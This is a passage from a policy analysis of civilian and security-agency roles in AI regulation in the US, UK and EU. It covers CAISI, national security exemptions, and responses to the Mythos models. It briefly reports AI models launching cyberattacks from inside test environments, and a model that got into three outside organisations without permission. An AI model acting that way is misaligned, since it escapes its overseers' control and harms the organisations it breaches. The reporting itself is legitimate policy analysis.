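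FEMA's older mission recovered only after a disaster that killed more than a thousand people. Some advocates think the mission will never be safe inside a security department. In *A Quick History of DHS FEMA*, NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, supports a bipartisan bill to make FEMA independent again.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and put it inside NIST. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), its first tasks included setting standards for testing models, developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, protecting privacy, and countering algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that treat some groups unfairly.

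Security was also an early part of the institute's work. According to its June 2024 slides (NIST, 2024), its tests would focus first on capabilities that could threaten national security. In a national security memorandum on AI that October, President Biden told the institute to run voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the American Institute of Physics reported. The memorandum also made the Commerce Department the government's main contact for AI developers on this testing.

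In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, including the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests together, attack models to find weaknesses, and assess risks ranging from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

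TRAINS was a better arrangement for the civilian side than NIST's 1989 memorandum with the NSA, because the institute chaired the task force and the announcement gave the NSA no power to delay the institute's work. But the institute depended on the other members for knowledge it lacked, such as how nuclear weapons work, so it had the same difficulty judging what they told it as NIST had with the NSA.

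When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the institute expected changes. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June, it no longer included "safety". Britain had already renamed its institute in February.

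The table compares the old institute's published goals and tasks with the mission in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The first quotation comes from NIST's May 2024 announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A central goal | "Advance the science of AI safety" | "lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security" |
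| Discrimination and privacy | Among its first tasks | Not mentioned |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Added in October 2024 | The focus of its evaluations |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Members of TRAINS | Partners in designing and running tests |
| Foreign models | No specific goal | Check rivals' models for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

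The 2024 changes were layering, because Biden's officials added security tasks and partners but left the original goals in place. The June 2025 change was mostly conversion. CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept testing models by voluntary agreement and still had no power over companies, but Lutnick gave it a different purpose. The rewritten mission could also be called a small case of displacement, since it omits some earlier tasks. Most of the security work, however, began before Lutnick's changes.

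Mahoney and Thelen's two conditions fit this case well. In July 2024, 50 organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists (2024), asked the Senate Commerce Committee to establish the institute in law, but Congress had not done so by the time Trump took office. Because the institute's defenders had no statute to cite and changing its mission required no vote, a cabinet secretary could redefine that mission in a press release. The Coast Guard, by contrast, kept its older duties in law even while it spent less time on them.

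A new name is weak evidence by itself that an agency's mission has changed. CAISI became CAISSI after Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence As Tech Leaders Agree*). But the mission given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

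### Did security work save the institute?

Some supporters of the institute were relieved by the June 2025 change. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick complained that officials used national security as a pretext for regulation, then promised that CAISI would hold AI systems to national security standards.

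The tasks that the new administration kept support MacKenzie's view. It kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and dropped the mentions of discrimination and privacy. If the institute had worked only on discrimination and privacy, Lutnick would have had much less reason to keep it. Its security expertise also gave it some influence later. In June 2026, the Commerce Department listened to CAISI about Anthropic's safeguards because CAISI could judge whether people could still use the model for hacking.

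Civilian work can even do well in a security agency. In the late 1930s President Roosevelt moved the Public Health Service from the Treasury, where health was a low priority, to a new Federal Security Agency that took it more seriously. But "security" in that name mostly meant things like pensions and health, so the example is better evidence for the value of sympathetic superiors than for the benefits of being housed with counter-terrorism or spying.

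The argument against security work is that it narrows what a civilian agency offers. A president choosing between CAISI and the NSA in a crisis would now find that both look mainly for threats to national security, and that the NSA has many more people. CAISI can still test in the open, and because it doesn't spy on foreign networks, it has no reason to want software flaws left unfixed. But it loses the advantage of openness when the White House can tell it to stop publishing, as happened in 2026.

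The loss may also be uneven. NIST's current page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after Trump signed the June order, so CAISI may find it easier to publicly criticize Chinese models than American ones. Selective criticism would be a poor substitute for a regulator that protects Americans from both.

Cuéllar describes an older example of new work crowding out inspections. From the 1970s to the 1990s, members of Congress pressed the federal firearms bureau to take on more criminal investigations without giving it matching resources. Between 1973 and 1994, the number of licensed gun dealers rose from about 152,000 to 251,000, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. The bureau inspected about 55% of dealers in 1969 and under 5% in 1998. An AI regulator that spent most of its time on foreign hackers could similarly keep its power to inspect American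 companies but rarely use it.

Security work therefore probably makes leaders more likely to use the regulator (premise 4) and the regulator less likely to keep its civilian purpose (premise 5). With the earlier invented probability of 0.7 for each, the gain from building a regulator was about 21 points. Suppose security skills raise the first probability to 0.9. The gain shrinks to about 16 points if the second probability falls to 0.5, but is still about 21 points if it falls only to 0.6. On these numbers, taking on security work is worthwhile only if the regulator can keep the second probability above roughly 0.6.

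The cases suggest some ways to do that. A statute would have made it harder for Lutnick to rewrite the institute's purpose, and separate funding for civilian tasks would have helped the Coast Guard more than a promise in the law did. Cuéllar also proposed an office inside DHS, staffed mainly by career officials, to monitor its environmental and safety work. The department already had such offices for privacy, civil liberties and drug enforcement. Another would have given congressional staff a contact when the inspections stopped, though he did not claim it would guarantee anything.

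## National security exemptions in AI laws

Many AI laws contain a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence activity. A civilian regulator may therefore have no say over how armies and intelligence services use AI. In 2001 President Bush had to bypass a court because Congress had given it authority over intelligence wiretaps. Under an AI law with a broad enough exemption, a leader who wanted security agencies in charge could avoid similar oversight legally.

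### Purpose, body and declaration

An exemption can depend on what a system is used for. Software that a contractor uses to analyse satellite photographs for an army would then be exempt, while the army's own payroll software would not. Other exemptions cover a particular body, such as the NSA, whatever it is doing. A law can also exempt anything that an official declares to be a matter of national security. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, a minister's certificate to that effect is conclusive evidence, although people it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal.

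Exemptions by declaration are the easiest to stretch, because an official only has to sign a declaration. To stretch an exemption for a particular body, a government has to move work to it, which people may notice. An exemption by purpose depends on facts about the use, so it may be the hardest to stretch if outsiders can check those facts. If the use is secret, a regulator may have only the user's word for its purpose, and the exemption then works much like one by declaration.

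### What the laws exempt

The EU's AI Act bases its national security exemption on a system's purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the EU left this clause unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The final wording exempts systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies. An earlier draft was unclear on this point, as the civil-society group ECNL (2022) complained.

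The word "exclusively" matters most when a system has several uses. Under *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage of the Act available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must make it comply with the Act, but the armies' use of it is exempt. A system built for intelligence agencies falls under the Act if someone later uses it for policing.

Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models on which companies build many of them. Two nearby exemptions for research mention both, so the drafters presumably knew the difference. On this reading, a company still has its duties for a general-purpose model even if an intelligence service is one of its customers. But the same article also says that the law does not affect member states' powers over national security, and a government would probably rely on that provision if the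 AI Office asked about a version made for its intelligence services.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Countries may also choose not to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Each government largely decides what those interests are, so it can come close to exempting an activity just by declaring it a matter of national security. However, the treaty includes an understanding that such activities will respect human rights law and democratic institutions, which Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does not.

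South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security. Under the Act, a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, so the government can adjust the exemption within those purposes without asking the legislature.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exemption based on who is acting. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security. This in effect lets a private company decide what national security requires it to withhold, but the company must keep the full text for five years and explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

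### What EU courts have said

European governments have long argued that EU law does not apply to national security, because the EU's founding treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's highest court rejected the broad form of this argument in two judgments on 6 October 2020.

Privacy International concerned British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications records from telephone and internet companies. Britain argued that EU law did not apply because the collection was a security matter. The court ruled that a security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The government had ordered private companies to process their customers' data, and EU privacy law covered that processing. The privacy law would not have applied if the agencies had intercepted the data themselves without imposing any duty on the companies.

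La Quadrature du Net concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records of everyone's communications. The court ruled that a government may order this when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review whether the threat is real. In a 2022 case about an Irish murder investigation, the court ruled that even very serious crime cannot be treated as equivalent to a threat to national security.

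These limits have had less effect than one might expect. In 2021, France's top administrative court accepted that the country faced the kind of threat required. The prime minister then began ordering companies to keep the records for a year at a time and has renewed the order repeatedly, so a measure meant for emergencies has become close to routine despite being subject to review.

According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Article 2(3) contravenes this case law, and a future ruling might narrow the exemption. This may overstate the conflict, because the court was interpreting a privacy law that placed duties on telecoms companies, and legislators can give a different law a smaller scope. The rulings do weaken the claim that the treaty forced legislators to limit the AI Act's scope.

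The older rulings may still matter for AI through other laws. If an intelligence service ordered a telephone company to run an AI system over its customers' messages, the system would be exempt from the AI Act, but EU privacy law would still apply because the company would be processing private communications on a government's orders.

### One model, three users

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model, then adapts it to help an intelligence service find suspects in video recordings. A police force later borrows the adapted system to look for burglars.

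| Who uses it | Rules in the European Union | Rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office can enforce | Voluntary federal testing, and California's publication duties |
| An intelligence service | National law, because the AI Act exempts this use | The service's own rules, presidential memoranda and the contract |
| The police | The AI Act again | White House policy on civilian AI for federal police, state and local law for others |

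Under the EU AI Act, the company keeps its duties for the public model throughout. When the police borrow the adapted system, they must make sure the system complies with the Act, even though nobody was required to design it to comply. The Act already bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The July 2026 amendments postponed its wider duties for high-risk police systems until December 2027.

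The exemption is easiest to abuse when the police want the system for counter-terrorism. The AI Act defines law enforcement to include preventing "threats to public security", while the court counts terrorism as a threat to national security, so the same search for a suspected bomber could fit either description. A Verfassungsblog post suggests that this overlap might limit the exemption, since a court could decide that the work was law enforcement. It could also widen the exemption in practice, because the police classify the work first and a court may never review their decision.

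### The exempt zone in the United States

Congress has written few rules for how American security agencies use AI, so presidents have mostly set them by memorandum. The federal government's ordinary AI policy exempts "national security systems". A statute defines these mainly by purpose, such as intelligence or weapons, and excludes systems used for routine work like payroll. But it also includes any system that must be protected as classified, so officials can widen the category by declaring more systems classified.

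President Biden's October 2024 memorandum left the evaluation of AI systems for the government's own national security use to the agencies that wanted to use them, according to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, was to lead voluntary testing of new models but not to carry out these evaluations.

The memorandum's accompanying framework, which AGORA also reproduces, did give those agencies detailed rules. They could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, nor could they remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other risky uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, they had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team review it. An agency's chief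 AI officer could waive these safeguards for up to a year at a time, but had to notify the department's head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the policy mostly let agencies "decide for themselves" how to reduce the risks, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. That was true, but Congress would at least have learned from the published count of waivers how often agencies exempted themselves.

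President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), forbids security agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. It has no list of high-impact uses and no public count of waivers. Officials had until early September to write a new policy for national security systems and a classified annex.

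A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little by itself, because such surveillance is already illegal. John Yoo's opinions after 2001 show how much the meaning of "unlawful" depends on who interprets the law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service.

Both memoranda allow waivers of up to a year. Under the 2024 memorandum, an agency needed a waiver to skip a safeguard, while under the 2026 memorandum it needs one to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the administration's policy, for instance by limiting how the government uses its models.

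That change removes one of the few outside limits on security agencies. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system their missions depend on. The government has a good reason for this, since soldiers should not lose a system in battle because a supplier disapproves. But private contracts had been setting limits that the law did not, and the memorandum did not replace them with any other independent limit.

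In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz disagree about how much the memo changed. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the administration moved testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. That is a fair description of tests on new models, but the agencies were already responsible for evaluating the systems they used. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, and his main doubt is whether this White House will follow it. Both want Congress to play a larger role, and Nguyen wants it to write the main safeguards into law.

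For now, the NSA is the closest thing to a regulator in this area, though it is also eager to use AI itself. The June memorandum required the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security work. A companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for national security systems.

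### Are exemptions worth having?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for exempting security agencies. A report on how a missile-defence system fails would help an enemy if it leaked, and it could leak even if only a few regulators were meant to read it. This risk justifies limiting who sees the report, but it does not show that nobody outside the agency should. The AI Act has police register many high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. Legislators could have required something similar of intelligence services.

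European legislators also had to respect the treaty. After the 2020 rulings, they could probably have regulated the companies that supply security agencies, but regulating how armies use their own systems would have been much riskier legally.

Politics may have mattered more than either. Negotiators settled the exemption in Article 2(3) in the final stages of talks on the AI Act, and some governments with votes in the Council, including France's, wanted to leave their security services unrestricted. The Act might not have passed without the exemption. As with NASA, an exemption may also give the armed forces less reason to oppose the civilian agency.

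These exemptions leave some of the most consequential uses of AI, including mass surveillance and the choice of military targets, outside the regulator's oversight. The regulator also learns less about what the best models can do, which makes it less useful in a crisis. The clause in the June 2026 memorandum against switching systems off could also keep a flawed model running in the military after a regulator had ordered its developer to withdraw it everywhere else.

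In an AI crisis, the civilian regulator's authority over the decisions most at issue depends largely on whether the exemption covers only the government's own use of AI. Under a clause like Article 2(3), a model on sale to the public is not exclusively for national security, so the regulator keeps its authority over the release even if the NSA or a European equivalent uses the same model. An exemption by declaration could let a single official remove that authority during the crisis, when the regulator most needs it.

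Legislators could limit an exemption to government use and let a judge or cleared inspector check whether the security claim is genuine, as the court required in La Quadrature du Net. The French experience suggests that such a reviewer may approve the claim year after year, but officials would still have to convince someone independent. Both the 2024 framework and the 2026 memorandum instead let agencies grant their own waivers and report them to the White House afterwards.

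## Britain and the European Union: civilian AI bodies with different powers

A national security exemption matters only if there is a regulator for it to limit. The United States, Britain and the European Union all had to decide how to respond to Mythos in 2026, but only the EU had a dedicated AI regulator, the AI Office. The American CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute are technical bodies. Comparing the three responses therefore gives some evidence of what legal powers add to a civilian AI body, though the governments differ in many other ways.

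| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in statute; a unit of NIST | None in statute; part of a government department | The AI Act of 2024; part of the European Commission |
| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn and impose fines |
| Money | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much as CAISI | Part of the Commission's budget |
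| Staff | Less than a third as many as the British institute | Over a hundred technical experts | More than 125 in 2025, including many who do not work on frontier models |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary, with an interruption in September 2026 | Can evaluate models, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those still in testing |
| Ties to intelligence services | Chairs a task force that includes the NSA | Works closely with part of GCHQ | Few, since the EU has no spy agency |

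The American figures and the comparisons with Britain come from Transformer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the number of British experts in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). CAISI's $15 million consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. A bill that a House committee considered in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Rasser estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, which would bring it roughly level with the British institute.

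### Britain: expertise without legal powers

Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on freedom of speech. Lutnick made a similar change to the American institute four months later. The British institute was still interested in AI that escapes human control. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle relayed a warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

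The institute belongs to a civilian department but works closely with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, so the institute has more direct access to the head of government than CAISI has.

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute tested it that month. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further progress on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text, and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. On 15 April, two ministers warned business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and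 Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

Results like these led the institute to revise its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

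OpenAI's published documents on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately. Neither body has legal powers, so the British institute's greater influence probably comes from its larger budget and staff, and from ministers who wanted to use its work.

Testing also carries risks. Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's test environments, the kind of accident the institute exists to prevent.

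The main weakness of voluntary testing became obvious in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. When an opposition leader asked about it in Parliament, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*), but he had no power to make Anthropic hand over the model.

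Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

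The White House dropped the request less than three weeks after it became public. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) quotes Narayan's careful answer about whether the testing would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

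A British law requiring access might have stopped Anthropic from choosing to skip the institute. It would have helped much less once the White House objected, because Anthropic could more easily stop selling a model in Britain than defy its own government.

The institute would probably also share responsibility for handling an AI crisis with a security agency. The institute and the NCSC are working out how Britain should respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. This arrangement would be close to the shared control that Leicht wants for the United States.

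### Burnham's proposals and the missing AI bill

Britain has no law on frontier AI. In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee AI, guided by the institute's findings (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). By November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this was inadequate, and it identified ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). For example, companies do not have to give the government access to their models or report incidents, and the government lacks powers to halt a model's deployment. The committee also notes that nothing guarantees action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

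In September, the same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to reply to its request for a meeting. Legislators can oversee a civilian body more easily than a secret one, but only if its staff make time to meet them.

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. Burnham read senior MPs part of the letter the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

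*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. Such committees can make decisions that bind the whole government, so ministers could use this one to settle in advance who would take charge of an AI crisis. The announcement does not cover who else will sit on the committee or how it will work with the National Security Council, where ministers meet the intelligence chiefs. If the council handled every serious crisis, the new committee would make little difference to civilian control.

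Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the group in 2027. It would have four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

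The institute will propose technical standards for discussion. The principles are sensible, but a compact would need the support of national laws before anyone could enforce them against a company.

The government's November budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of it. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mainly regulates organisations that hackers might attack, rather than companies that develop AI models.

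It is uncertain whether there will also be an AI bill. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. Burnham has since indicated that he wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Narayan made a good argument against waiting in his October speech. He recalled that laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created a four-person inspectorate to enforce them. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, because it has capable inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

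### The EU AI Office: legal powers that arrived late

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Act applies whichever is higher. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not delay these powers.

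Even so, the AI Office's powers began almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In the spring, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office had its powers (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

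Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. The American export controls of June interrupted this process, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

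The AI Office's new powers may have led Anthropic to move faster, but the company had made its offer before the office gained them. ENISA is also separate from the AI Office, and there is no public sign that the AI Office itself has tested Mythos.

The Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*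 (2026)).

In October the Commission disclosed that the Office had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. This case is the best evidence in the comparison for giving a civilian body legal powers. CAISI and the British institute can only ask for more when they find a company's account incomplete, while the AI Office can fine a company that refuses a valid request.

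However, the requests might not survive a legal challenge. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from development, and that requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If a court ruled that the exemption covers such models, the EU's regulator would have no authority over accidents like the one at OpenAI.

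The Office may also lack the skills to use its powers well. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Office needs to be able to evaluate a model's hacking abilities itself rather than take the developer's word for them. CEPS adds that legal duties on DeepSeek achieved little once people could copy its models freely. Britain's institute has much more experience of this kind of testing.

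### American companies and national armies

The AI Office can remove a model from the European market, but it cannot make an American company supply one against its government's orders. When the Commerce Department's June order took Fable and Mythos offline, Europeans lost access along with everyone else, and a stronger AI Act would not have restored it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* treats the episode as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" and recommends that Europe depend less on foreign technology.

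European governments therefore had fewer decisions to make than the US government. The US had already acted, so neither Britain nor the EU had to choose between a civilian and a military body to take a dangerous model off the market. The year's events provide little evidence about premise 4 in Europe, because no European leader had a strong reason to bypass a civilian AI body.

The Commission's control of AI policy is also only weak evidence that the AI Office kept security agencies from taking over. The EU has no army or spy agency that could have done so, because defence and intelligence belong to its member states. The AI Act also exempts their military and security uses of AI. Little is public about what national intelligence services did when Mythos appeared, and they may have used or studied it without telling the AI Office.

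A dangerous model from a European developer, such as the French company Mistral, would be a better test. The AI Office would have authority over the model's sale, but the French government could claim that France's security was at stake and that EU law left the matter to national governments.

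## What makes an agency hard to bypass

Presidents have bypassed an existing surveillance court, public health agency and AI testing unit. The design of a civilian AI regulator therefore matters, as well as whether it is in place before a crisis. Political scientists have studied which agencies last and which politicians find hard to overrule.

### Which agencies survive

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) covers 423 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them (59%) had ended. Lewis counts a major reorganisation as an ending, but not a new name or a transfer to another department. When an agency ended, its work usually moved to another agency.

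Congress can insulate an agency from the president by creating it in a statute, exempting it from the White House's normal budget review, giving its leaders fixed terms, or limiting how many of them can come from one party. Lewis found that each of these protections was associated with a longer life for the agency, even after he controlled for its size, its type of work and the politics of the time.

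His model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the lifetime by *e* to the power *b*:

| Feature | Coefficient | Lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Exempt from normal budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limits on members from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Regulatory duties | 0.94 | 2.6 |
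| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

On these estimates, an agency with none of the features typically lasts about 10 years. Creating the agency by statute raises that to about 16 years, and also giving it regulatory duties raises it to about 40. CAISI resembles the first kind of agency, and the regulator that advocates want resembles the third. The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain in the table. Lewis also found a very large effect for agencies that presidents had no power to reorganise, but only one of those agencies ended, so he advises caution about the size of the effect.

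Lewis's explanation is that presidents' views change more abruptly than those of Congress. An insulated agency keeps doing roughly what most legislators can accept, so they have little reason to abolish it. He assumes this link without testing it, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies.

An agency can also survive without having influence. The surveillance court and the CDC both outlived the decisions that bypassed them. Lewis's data therefore support premise 3, that a regulator would exist when the crisis came, much more than premise 4, that a leader would use it. A later survey of senior officials under Presidents Obama and Trump is consistent with this. Devins and Lewis (2023) argue in *The Independent Agency Myth* that Republicans are wrong to think independent agencies are incompatible with presidential control, and that Democrats are wrong to reflexively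 defend the agencies' expertise and influence.

### Reputation and original design

Daniel Carpenter thinks agencies earn their power mostly after Congress creates them. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he compared the Post Office, the Agriculture Department and the Interior Department between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Agriculture Department won unusual freedom to make policy because their officials had goals of their own, could carry them out, and had admirers in many unconnected groups. The Post Office, for example, became popular by delivering mail to farms, then won permission to carry parcels and run savings banks over the objections of delivery companies and bankers. The Interior Department never built a comparable reputation.

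Carpenter later applied the idea to the FDA, which became famous in 1962 because its reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Such a reputation helps explain why the White House dropped its objections to the FDA's vaccine standards in 2020, even though the president could have fired the agency's commissioner at any time.

Carpenter's agencies took decades to build their reputations through work the public could see, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a regulator ready within a year or two. An AI regulator could earn credit for recalling a faulty model, but hardly anyone would hear about a theft it helped prevent.

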